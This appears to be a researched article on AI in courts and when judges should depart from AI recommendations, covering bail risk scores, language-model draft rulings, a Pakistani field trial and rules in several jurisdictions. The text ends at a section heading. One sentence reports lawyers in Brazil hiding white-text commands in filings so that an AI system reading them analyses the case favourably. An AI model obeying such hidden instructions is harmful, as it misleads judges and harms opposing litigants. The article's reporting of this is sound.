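# When judges should override AI recommendations

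## Judges, AI recommendations and the power to depart from them

Judges in a growing number of courts receive recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems when deciding cases. A recommendation may be a number, such as a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, with a suggested outcome, or it may be a draft ruling with reasons and citations, which the judge can sign, rewrite or discard. The final decision has mostly remained with the judge. Brazil's National Justice Council, which oversees the country's courts, lets judges use AI to draft rulings, but the judge must check and revise the draft and stays fully responsible for the decision, Itabira Online reported when the council adopted the rule in February 2025. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026,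 commits the courts to AI that supports judicial decision-making and does not replace it.

An override is a judge's decision that departs from the AI recommendation. A judge may jail a defendant with a low risk score or release one with a high score. Either override may correct a bad recommendation or replace a good one with a worse decision. Whether an override helps depends on the case and a good deal on the kind of AI system that produced the recommendation.

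### Two kinds of tool

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In a court that uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common American risk tool, the judge has the defendant's score and a suggested decision, such as release with a duty to report to an officer. A risk tool is a statistical formula that uses a few recorded facts about a person to estimate the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest. Studies of bail call either of these misconduct.

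The formulas are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, reports that the PSA uses nine factors. Its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, rounded to whole numbers for easier scoring. COMPAS, a commercial tool often discussed in debates about algorithmic fairness, seems to work in a similar additive way, though its maker documents little. The review identifies only one real-world use of more advanced machine learning for this purpose, at the Pennsylvania parole board. A formula like the PSA's gives the same score to any two defendants who match on its factors, however much they differ in other ways.

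In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a product built on language models (AI systems that read and write text). About six civil judges received access, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The software condenses hundreds of pages of filings and uses samples of a judge's own writing to draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before they hear argument. CalMatters reported that it combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that court documents point to possible later uses in criminal cases. A judge preparing to rule on a motion to dismiss might therefore start with a draft that denies it, written in a style close to the judge's own.

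Risk tools and language models fail in different ways. A risk tool leaves out almost everything about a person, and its output is a forecast with no legal content. A language model can process the whole file and still get the law or the record wrong, in fluent prose that gives no sign of the error. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes orders from two American federal judges whose staff had used AI in drafting them. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and recorded motions to dismiss as denied when the court had granted them.

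Overrides are easier to identify with a PSA sheet than with a draft ruling. If the sheet suggests release and the judge orders detention, anyone can see and count the departure. With a draft ruling, correcting a citation is editing and granting a motion that the draft denied is an override, but a judge may also do something in between, keeping the result and replacing the ground for it. That is a real departure, since later courts may follow the ground, but it leaves little trace unless somebody keeps the draft.

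### Hard cases and aberrant cases

A case is hard when the law does not settle the result, or when plainly applying the law would conflict with its purpose or with other values. A long or complex case, such as a dispute over ten thousand invoices, can still be legally simple.

*"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked groups of programmers to automate the enforcement of New York speed limits. Some groups had to code the letter of the law and others its intent. For the same driving, the letter-of-the-law programs issued 498.33 tickets on average and the intent-of-the-law programs 1.50. The speed data was complete, but the programmers still had to interpret what the rule was for. They had to decide whether four miles an hour over the limit deserved a ticket, how much sensor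 error to allow, and whether several violations close together counted as one. Results varied widely even within the letter-of-the-law group, where the standard deviation was about 453 tickets, almost as large as the average.

A case is aberrant when its decisive facts are missing from the system's data, wrongly recorded there, or rare in it. Suppose a defendant missed a court date while under anaesthetic in hospital. The score counts the absence against the defendant, but the discharge papers show the judge the reason for it. The case of an eighty-year-old arrested for the first time is aberrant for a different reason. The record is accurate, but the formula was fitted mostly to much younger people, so it is based on little data about defendants that old. The law may be perfectly clear in both cases.

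The case of the driver at four miles over is only hard, and the patient's is only aberrant, but a case can be both. Suppose a defendant on curfew drives a neighbour to the emergency room at midnight, and the file records only a curfew violation. The judge has to discover the reason for the drive and then decide whether to make an exception to the rule. A judge who is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the other.

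### What the judge sees and the tool does not

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a compact account of how a judge and a risk tool come to disagree. Let Y stand for what the defendant would do if released. The tool works from recorded facts X, such as age, charges and criminal history, and its prediction is a function of those facts alone:

Ŷ_M = f(X)

The judge has X as well. The judge also has further facts U, which never enter the tool's data; Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. Economists would call U the judge's private information. And the judge is open to noise, ε, meaning cues that stand out but carry little or no information about Y, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. The judge's prediction is therefore:

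Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

Noise can come from well outside the courtroom. Crootof cites research by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

Suppose a hundred defendants are identical on X, and a tool correctly estimates that each has a 20 per cent chance of missing court. It recommends releasing all of them, and twenty will miss court. The hearing reveals that ten of the hundred have given up their flats and bought one-way tickets, and six of those ten will not come back. A judge who detains the ten prevents six missed court dates and jails four people who would have returned. Another judge detains ten defendants for looking sullen, which is unrelated to whether they will return. On average, that judge jails two who would have missed court and eight who would have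 appeared, the same result as choosing ten at random. Both judges overrode the tool ten times, but the first added information to its estimate, while the second added error.

U and noise may feel the same to a judge. This scheme counts remorse as U and demeanour as noise, yet judges infer remorse largely from demeanour. Whether a tattoo counts as U or noise depends on whether tattooed defendants miss court more often than others with the same record, and a single judge probably sees too few outcomes, too late, to find out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe override rates as high and the evidence on when overrides help as limited.

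Judge and tool can disagree for two further reasons. The functions f and g can differ, so that a judge with no private information weighs the recorded facts differently, perhaps giving a recent arrest more importance than the formula does. Such an override relies on the judge's weighting being better than the tool's. The judge can also consider aims such as deterrence and retribution, and so may accept the forecast entirely and still depart from the suggested outcome. In many aberrant cases the decisive fact is in U, while in a hard case even a perfect forecast of Y would leave the decision open. The notation has no separate symbol for a recorded fact that is false, such as an excusable absence logged as flight, and that gap matters in practice because a judge can sometimes correct the record.

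Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also separate three questions that people often confuse: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and what happens when judges receive its predictions as advice. A tool that does well on one may not do well on the next. For example, a tool could predict better than every judge in a court but change nothing because the judges disregard it.

The framework was built for risk tools and fits language models less neatly. For a drafted ruling, X is the text of the file, which may run to hundreds of pages, and U is only what the file leaves out. The outcome, Y, is also harder to establish. Whether a defendant returned to court is recorded, but the legal correctness of an opinion is, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, intrinsically difficult to measure. Language models also introduce noise of their own. Ho and Martin point to research in which models'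 judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal words shifted sharply with the exact phrasing of the prompt. Some noise is deliberate. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, reported that lawyers in Brazil have hidden commands in court filings, in white type that a judge cannot see but an AI system can read, in the hope of a favourable analysis.

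### The debate of 2019

The idea of a judge and a machine working as a team took shape in American law reviews in 2019. Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, developed her article from her response to a manuscript by Tim Wu at a *Columbia Law Review* symposium. Wu expected courts to adopt AI and survive it. He thought better results in hard cases might depend for a long time on a human quality, whether moral reasoning, sensitivity to evolving norms or a practical sense of what works. He also thought the public might accept a court's decision more deeply than a program's, even when the two decisions were the same.

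Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots*, was much readier to let software judge. He proposed that a program should count as an adequate substitute for a person if it performs at least as well as about ten average performers in the field, and he made no exception for judges. His test depends on a stable idea of good judging, but Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expected AI in the courts to change that idea. They argued that people would come to want standardised "codified justice" more and "equitable justice", which values discretion and mercy, less. They also thought that hybrids of human and AI judging could combine the worst of both if market forces settled the design.

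Crootof thought a hybrid of human and AI judging was the likely future and called it "cyborg justice". It could mean an AI that assists a human judge, much like a career law clerk, or a tiered system in which software decides small claims and a person hears the appeals. She saw gains in speed and consistency but also new problems of misplaced trust, and she warned that law written into software may stop changing. She argued for keeping a human involved because human judges are sensitive to context, including extenuating circumstances and changing social norms. They can also apply a rule flexibly, where AI is "brittle", and they must give reasons. The public currently sees their decisions as more legitimate, which probably makes people more likely to comply.

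All four claims need testing, and Crootof herself gave some reasons to doubt them. She granted that human judges are famously inconsistent and may also be black boxes. She also cited a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people rated a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but that the origin of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision.

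She was also writing in November 2019, before modern language models. The AI she described detects patterns and excels in narrow settings with clear right answers, such as chess, and she called a generalist AI judge infeasible "absent a breakthrough in machine intelligence". That breakthrough has come for reading and writing law. Ho and Martin report that the best model now scores nearly 89 per cent on LegalBench, a standard set of legal reasoning tasks, and that contract law professors in a blinded study preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors about three times in four. But in their own trial, when they asked a model a question that misstated what an earlier case had held, it based its answer on the misstatement.

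Some of Crootof's four claims have held up better than others. The claim about context still looks strong when the judge is compared with a formula that has nine inputs, but weaker when the comparison is with a system that has the whole file. Giving reasons no longer separates judges from machines as it once did, because a language model will produce reasons for whatever result the user asks for, though those reasons may have nothing to do with how the result was reached.

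### How far judges use AI

The most careful figures come from the American federal courts and cover only language models. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in their study population about twelve products, from ChatGPT to the AI research feature in the legal database Westlaw (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 judges who responded, 38.4 per cent had never used any of the products in their work, and only 22.4 per cent used at least one weekly or daily.

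Most of this use does not involve a recommendation on the result. Thirty per cent of judges used AI for legal research, and 15.5 per cent used it to review documents. Two judges (1.8 per cent) used it to draft orders or other filed documents. Five used it to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make them.

Some of the survey's figures are uncertain. Fewer than one judge in four responded, those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond, and only six appeals judges took part. Fifteen respondents reported using one of the listed products but then said that they did not use AI in their work. Judges may also not know how AI is used in their own chambers, where they reported that staff use it somewhat more than they do. About a fifth of judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge reported that a law clerk had finished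 a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write its own version, which cited eleven cases, ten of them fake.

Later reports from the United States are anecdotal and suggest that AI use is spreading. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (March 2026) described federal judges trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. A magistrate judge in Florida had used it during a hearing to research a point that came up.

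Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ) counted 157 AI projects in the courts in its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), 92 of them finished and in regular use. It classed 82 as generative, the type that produces texts, summaries and draft rulings. Camargo (2026), in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*, put AI use in the judiciary at 94 per cent, a figure that appears to count institutions, not individual judges. Motta, in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2 December 2026), reported from the council's data that judges' use of AI had surged and that only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclose it. Litigants in Brazil will seldom know whether a ruling began as an AI draft, let alone whether the judge changed the result.

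Brazilian judges differ widely in how they use AI. Galf interviewed Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge who encourages her staff to avoid it, partly because she knows each assistant's weak points but not a machine's. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a São Paulo judge, reads the file and decides the case before he asks Claude for a draft. He refuses to discuss the merits with it beforehand because he thinks that would bias him. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, who moved to a civil court with a huge and repetitive caseload, has written a long, reusable prompt for Gemini that includes the legal positions he usually takes. In complex cases he does his own analysis first and steers the exchange. In repetitive ones he sometimes enters only the reusable prompt, and he and his staff then check the output against the file. Madeira Dezem has no recommendation on the result to override, since he has already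 decided the case when he requests the draft. In Corcioli's repetitive cases Gemini's proposal comes first, so any override would have to happen during the check against the file.

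## Deciding what the machine may do and what the judge must decide

Madeira Dezem and Corcioli each chose the order in which they worked, and that order largely determined whether there was any recommendation to override. More often, a court or legislature makes this choice for many judges at once when it buys a tool or writes rules for using one. The machine may advise the judge before the decision, write a draft for the judge to approve or rewrite, or decide the case itself, subject to appeal to a person. The court may instead limit it to supporting work, such as transcripts and timelines, with no role in deciding the outcome. Many courts combine these arrangements, and a single product can be used for several of them.

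### Advice before the judge decides

A PSA sheet is advice of this kind. The judge reads the score and the suggested outcome, hears the lawyers and then decides. An override takes no extra work, because an order to detain is about as quick to make as an order to release. The judge also keeps direct contact with the defendant, which provides much of the judge's private information.

The timing of the advice is a problem because people who see a number before they form their own estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Early advice may also change what the judge finds out. A judge who has already read "release" may not ask why the defendant has given up a flat. But early information can also prompt questions. A judge who sees a missed court date on the sheet has a reason to ask about it, and may learn that the defendant was in hospital.

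A court could have judges record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice. The court would then learn how often judges change their decisions after seeing the advice, and in which direction. This takes time that a busy bail court may not have, and a judge who has recorded a view may stick to it despite good advice. It still seems the better order when a wrong decision would be serious and the hearing is long enough.

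### A draft to approve or rewrite

A draft ruling saves more labour than advice does, which explains its appeal to courts with large backlogs. It also makes disagreeing with the machine slower than agreeing. If checking and signing a draft takes twenty minutes and writing the opposite ruling takes three hours, a judge with a modest doubt about the result must weigh that doubt against everything else on the day's list.

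In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) connect Brazil's early adoption of court AI with its litigation rate, one of the highest in the world. In February 2025, the country's Superior Court of Justice, which hears appeals on federal law, introduced STJ Logos, a system that summarises the decision under appeal and analyses whether certain appeals are admissible. This admissibility analysis is already a recommendation, because an inadmissible appeal fails.

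Ferrari and colleagues describe China's Same Type Case Reference system, in which software finds and analyses similar past cases and drafts judgments. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court directed that AI output is for the judge's reference only and that AI may not decide in a judge's place. Drafting from similar cases should make rulings more consistent. But the software can only match cases on recorded features, so when a dispute has one unusual and decisive fact, the judge may receive a draft suited to ordinary cases.

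The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, launched its "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for construction disputes in which the parties agree to a decision based only on documents. The system is less independent than its name suggests. It reads the submissions, sets out each side's claims and asks the parties to confirm that it has understood them. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and signs. The association developed the system using more than 1,500 past construction awards.

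Two features of this design make a draft safer than it would be in most courts. The parties can correct a misunderstanding before the system drafts anything, which guards against one source of aberrant cases. There is also no hearing where witnesses give evidence in person, so the human arbitrator works from the same documents as the machine and has little private information to lose. Neither feature helps much with a hard case, because a contract can be open to two readings even when the file is complete, and the human arbitrator will start from a draft that already argues for one of them.

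A Quebec case shows what can happen without such a procedure. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that the province's Superior Court annulled an August 2025 arbitration award because it relied on precedents that did not exist, probably invented by an AI system. Justice Martin Sheehan ruled that the arbitrator could not delegate his power to decide to a third party, much less to a language model. The delegation was discovered because the precedents were fake. An arbitrator who signed an unread draft with genuine citations would have delegated just as much, but the losing party would have found it much harder to prove.

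### A machine decision with an appeal to a person

Estonia was for years the standard example of machine judging. *Wired* reported in March 2019 that the country's justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for disputes of less than €7,000, with a right of appeal to a human judge. In February 2022 the ministry published a correction denying that there had been any such project, or even the ambition for one. It was instead looking at automating procedural steps, including parts of the payment order procedure. In that procedure, a creditor asks the court to order payment of a debt, and the debtor can stop the order by objecting.

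The idea, which Crootof also considered, has some attractions. Most small claims are routine, so a machine could decide them within days and leave judges free for the disputed cases. Overrides would also be easy to study, because each would be recorded as a reversal.

The weakness is that the losing party has to start the override. A tenant who loses a €400 deposit in the machine's decision and has a 40 per cent chance of winning an appeal would recover €160 on average. If appealing costs €200 in fees and lost wages, a sensible tenant gives up, and the court's statistics count the decision as accepted. The people who do appeal will tend to have larger sums at stake, better advice or more persistence, and their cases may not be the ones the machine got wrong. If the appeal court considers only the facts already on the record, it may repeat the machine's mistake in an unusual case.

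An objection like the one in the payment order procedure avoids much of the difficulty of an ordinary appeal. The debtor does not have to show that anybody made a mistake, and a judge then considers the case afresh. A court that wants machines to make decisions would do better to copy this procedure than the ordinary appeal, though it would still depend on people reading their post and understanding their rights.

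Official bodies have shown little enthusiasm for letting AI decide cases. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 European states, has draft guidelines on generative AI in courts that guarantee effective access to a human judge and prevent AI output from ever being binding. Canada's Federal Court indicated that it would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

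### A split by task

The most cautious arrangement limits the machine to preparatory work and leaves the decision to the judge. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, describes two American federal judges who work roughly this way. Allison Goddard keeps a language model open through the day to search case records. Xavier Rodriguez uses one to summarise testimony and draft questions for hearings. Neither uses it for matters that call for more discretion, such as bail or custody.

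If the machine never proposes a result, the judge has none to defer to. Some of these tasks may even help the judge learn more about the case. A list of suggested questions, for example, can bring out facts that nobody put in the file, while an early recommendation may keep them from coming out.

A summary can steer a decision without recommending one. If a tenant mentions only once in two hundred pages of testimony that the landlord had agreed to late payment, a two-page summary could omit the remark and still be accurate in every sentence. A judge who relied on that summary would decide the case without considering the remark, and would not know there was anything to override. Dividing tasks between the machine and the judge therefore works best when the judge can easily check the output against the source, as with a transcript or a search that links to each page, and less well when the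 machine selects what to include.

Courts also disagree about which tasks lie outside the decision. The Superior Court of Québec ran a pilot from December 2025 to March 2026 with 22 volunteer judges, about 11 per cent of its bench (*Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). They could use AI for tasks including research, translation and draft judgments, but not for decision-making, according to *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025). A draft judgment normally contains both reasons and a result, so the line between permitted and prohibited uses fell within a single document.

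### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The first large field experiment with a language model for judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant unrelated to Ferrari and colleagues' article of the same name. When a judge enters a question, a keyword search finds the ten best-matching passages in 129,235 rulings and statutes. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages.

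The 1,559 judges who took part were volunteers and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers assigned them at random to three arms:

| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Access with general training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted arm was so large because demand was high and the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the judges, asked for more places in it. The arm's course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and the teachers repeatedly discussed invented citations and the need to check sources.

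Judges who received targeted training used the tool much more. Compared with the control group, they logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts. Judges who had the same tool but took the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts, so giving judges accounts did little to increase use.

The training also changed what judges asked for. Compared with the other judges who had access, those in the targeted arm used the tool more to improve text and produce summaries, and less for open legal questions, as the course had recommended. Invented answers are more likely on such questions, and checking takes longer. In nearly 60 per cent of the prompts that the researchers classified, judges sought information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the conclusion and wanted help expressing it. In another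 fifth, judges handed over substantive work, although the tool had been introduced for bounded tasks. They asked what the right decision was, or had the tool produce reasoning or a whole order with little input of their own.

Mehmood and colleagues estimated the effect on output from district-level court statistics, since Pakistan does not publish them by judge. They compared changes in output in districts where many judges had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024 with changes in districts where few had. In the median district, about 20 per cent of judges had received both. The estimates imply that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases in the year than it would have with no trained judges, an increase of 6.3 per cent on the average district's total.

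That estimate is less certain than the findings on use. The two arms with general training started their courses only in February 2025, after the court statistics end, so the 6.3 per cent is the joint effect of the tool and the training. It also looks large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase and were otherwise typical, each would have resolved about 32 per cent more cases with a tool they prompted roughly five times a week. Perhaps a few prompts saved a lot of time, or trained judges helped their colleagues. The result held up in several of the researchers' statistical checks, but a second year of data would be welcome.

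Appeals did not rise. A district with 20 percentage points more trained judges had about 0.15 fewer appeals per thousand resolved cases, a fall of less than 1 per cent, but this result was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. The researchers also examined about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted through the courses. Opinions from judges with JudgeGPT contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-written, but readability and length hardly changed. A language model compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training, and rated the later opinion better in about 59 per cent of pairs in the targeted arm and 42 per cent in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers judged a sample of the pairs, and their choices matched the model's about 71 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they matched each other's.

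### Why these measures miss hard cases

These results are reassuring about ordinary work, but they are very weak evidence of whether judges decided hard cases well, because an appeal rate averages all of a court's cases. In a district with a thousand cases, thirty of them hard, an assistant might lead judges to decide ten of the hard cases worse than before, and three of the people harmed might appeal when they would otherwise have had no cause to. If clearer writing in the other 970 cases persuaded four losing parties not to appeal, the overall rate would still fall.

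An appeal is also a poor sign of error in a hard case. Where the law is unsettled, the parties may appeal a well-reasoned ruling because both want a higher court to settle the point. The loser may not appeal a wrong ruling if it is fluent enough to convince them, or if they have run out of money. Reversals would be better evidence, but cases take years to pass through Pakistan's higher courts, and the researchers do not have those results yet.

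The text measures have a different gap: a reader who sees only the opinion can assess its clarity, its handling of the stated facts and its argument, but cannot tell whether the judge left out the fact that should have decided the case. A polished opinion built on an incomplete summary would score well. To learn about hard cases, researchers would need to select them in advance and have experienced judges decide them independently from the full file. They would then need to compare how often judges with and without the tool reached a defensible result, and record what the tool had proposed. The Pakistani trial was not designed to count overrides, so it cannot show whether judges rejected JudgeGPT's suggestions in the right cases.

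### Malenchik and Loomis

American courts began limiting how far judges could defer to risk tools well before judges had language models. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court considered two questionnaires that a trial judge had used in sentencing a man for receiving stolen property. One scored the risk of reoffending and the other screened for substance abuse. The court let judges consider the scores alongside other evidence, for example when choosing between prison and probation or designing a treatment programme. But it did not let them treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, or substitute it for their own judgment on the length of the sentence.

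*State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, is better known because it involved COMPAS. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not challenge a formula that was a trade secret, and because the formula used data about groups when he was entitled to an individual sentence. He also objected to its use of gender.

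The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about its limits, including the secrecy of the formula, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin at the time, and concerns that it disproportionately rated minority offenders as higher risk.

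The requirement of independent support is hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to justify a sentence that the other factors don't support, and doesn't need it for one they do. But the same factors will often support either three years or five, and a high score can lead the judge to choose five without leaving any trace in the reasons. Loomis's trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but nobody, including him, could check. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to sharpen the rule by saying that judges may consider a score but not rely on it, a difference that also exists mainly in the judge's mind.

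Both decisions restrain a judge who follows a score too readily, but they offer little help to a defendant whose judge ignores a low score for a bad reason.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system as well as the judge. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. Systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk, so a European version of the AI arbitrator could be covered. Purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is not high-risk. The Act also exempts narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to work a person has already completed, provided that the system poses no significant risk and does not profile individuals.

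Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity. Article 14 is binding and requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

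In effect, Article 14 guarantees that a judge can override the system, but it sets no standard for when a judge should. A court could satisfy much of the article with judges who approve every draft, even though human overseers often miss a machine's errors. The Act also may not cover a simple points formula like the PSA's, because it defines an AI system by its capacity to infer outputs and its preamble excludes rules that people alone have defined.

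The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court systems. Since February 2025, the EU has separately banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. According to Ferrari and colleagues, Brazil's court rules also prohibit predicting reoffending from personality traits and attach safeguards to other high-risk uses.

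### England and Wales, Quebec and the American state courts

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the October 2026 position statement from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, which is mainly addressed to the senior judges and officials who choose and introduce AI tools. Scottish Legal News reports in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* that AI may not decide the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled, and a steering group must assess new products and uses before they go ahead.

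Much depends on the word "displace", because a judge who hands the reasoning to a machine has plainly broken the rule, while one who reads a machine's analysis, thinks about it and agrees arguably has not. Separate guidance for individual judges is more cautious. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* summarises it as allowing AI to help with condensing long texts and with administration, but warning judges against using it for legal research or analysis. The pilots have mostly kept to the kinds of task this guidance allows. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies and document analysis among the uses tested.

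Quebec's courts had gone much further less than six weeks earlier, on 31 August, when their heads signed the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. A March 2026 *La Presse* report that a judge's decision cited nonexistent cases had added urgency to work on new rules, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The guidelines are formally recommendations, but they are firmly worded. Under them, a judge must not use generative AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate the reasons for a decision.

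That leaves a short list of tasks, all subject to checking against the source. A judge may use AI to correct the language of a text other than a draft judgment, to arrange facts the judge has already identified into a chronology, or to find information in a specified document. AI may also summarise testimony, if the summary is strictly descriptive. Quebec's courts distinguish between reporting what somebody said, in what order, and selecting what is relevant or credible, which they reserve for the judge. The distinction is sensible, and it explains why the tenant's missing remark is dangerous. But it is difficult to maintain, because any summary much shorter than its source must omit things, and choosing what to omit requires some idea of what matters.

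The Quebec guidelines end with an optional checklist, which covers whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. A bail court could use the same safeguard against anchoring, though in Quebec it applies to tasks that should not affect the outcome anyway. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reported a complaint by the lawyer Dmitry Shniger that the courts had listed prohibitions without telling judges how to use the technology properly. That is a little unfair, since the guidelines also list permitted tasks and include instructions for checking. But the courts state that they do not aim to encourage adoption, and they had no approved tool to offer their judges.

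American state courts have a looser scheme. *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) divides court uses of AI into four tiers of risk. It comes from a consortium of the National Center for State Courts, which advises and supports those courts, and the Thomson Reuters Institute, the legal publisher's research institute. Summarising a meeting is minimal risk and needs general supervision. Drafting an opinion is moderate risk, and a person must verify the citations and the quality. Any prediction of reoffending for bail or sentencing is high risk and requires "meaningful human review, revision, and ultimate decision-making". Automated decisions about life and death, family relations, incarceration, health or housing are unacceptable.

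The tiers are easy to explain because they follow what is at stake for the person, but they fit drafting badly. The consortium defines high-risk uses as those that may affect a person's rights, and an opinion that dismisses a claim does that. Another NCSC text partly fixes this by placing in the unacceptable tier the assessment of witnesses' credibility and any use where even an initial draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". Read strictly, that would move many draft opinions from the second tier to the fourth. The list of unacceptable decisions also omits ordinary money claims, the kind Estonia's imaginary robot judge was to handle, although the consortium separately insists that AI should never be the final arbiter of any court decision.

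The differences are easiest to see when each set of rules meets the same two situations:

| Rules | A risk score at sentencing | An AI draft with reasons and a result | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Malenchik* | May guide how a sentence is served, but not its length | Not addressed | Precedent in Indiana |
| *Loomis* | May inform supervision, but not the choice of prison or the severity of the sentence | Not addressed | Precedent in Wisconsin |
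| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk if the tool counts as AI | High-risk, with a human able to override | Law, with these duties due in December 2027 |
| England and Wales | No specific rule, but AI may not displace discretion | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | Judicial policy |
| Quebec | Outside the guidelines unless generative AI is involved | Judges should not use one | Recommendations |
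| NCSC consortium | High risk, so a person must review and decide | Moderate risk, so a person must verify | Guidance |

The sharpest disagreement is over drafts. Under the consortium's guide, a judge in an American state court could have a language model draft an opinion and then check it carefully. A Quebec judge who did the same would be ignoring the advice of every court in the province. Quebec's approach gives up most of the time that a draft would save, which Pakistan's results suggest may be considerable, but its rule is easier to enforce. A court can check a tool's logs to see whether a judge asked it to write reasons, but it cannot learn from any log how much weight a Wisconsin judge gave to a COMPAS score.

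## Checking what the recommendation measures

Before giving a risk score any weight, a judge has to find out which event it predicts, how well it predicts that event, and whether the law makes the decision depend on it. The names of the outcomes can mislead. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) supports courts that use the PSA, and its *How the PSA Works* defines "failure to appear" as missing a pretrial hearing where the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Someone who mixes up the date and comes in the next morning can therefore count the same as someone who has left the country. A "new criminal arrest" includes a citation that sends the person home with a court date, and it does not require a conviction.

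If a bail law allows detention only to prevent flight or serious danger, neither outcome quite matches the legal test. The score is still relevant, because people who flee miss court. But a person with a 30 per cent chance of missing a hearing may have only a small chance of fleeing.

### From recorded facts to a suggested outcome

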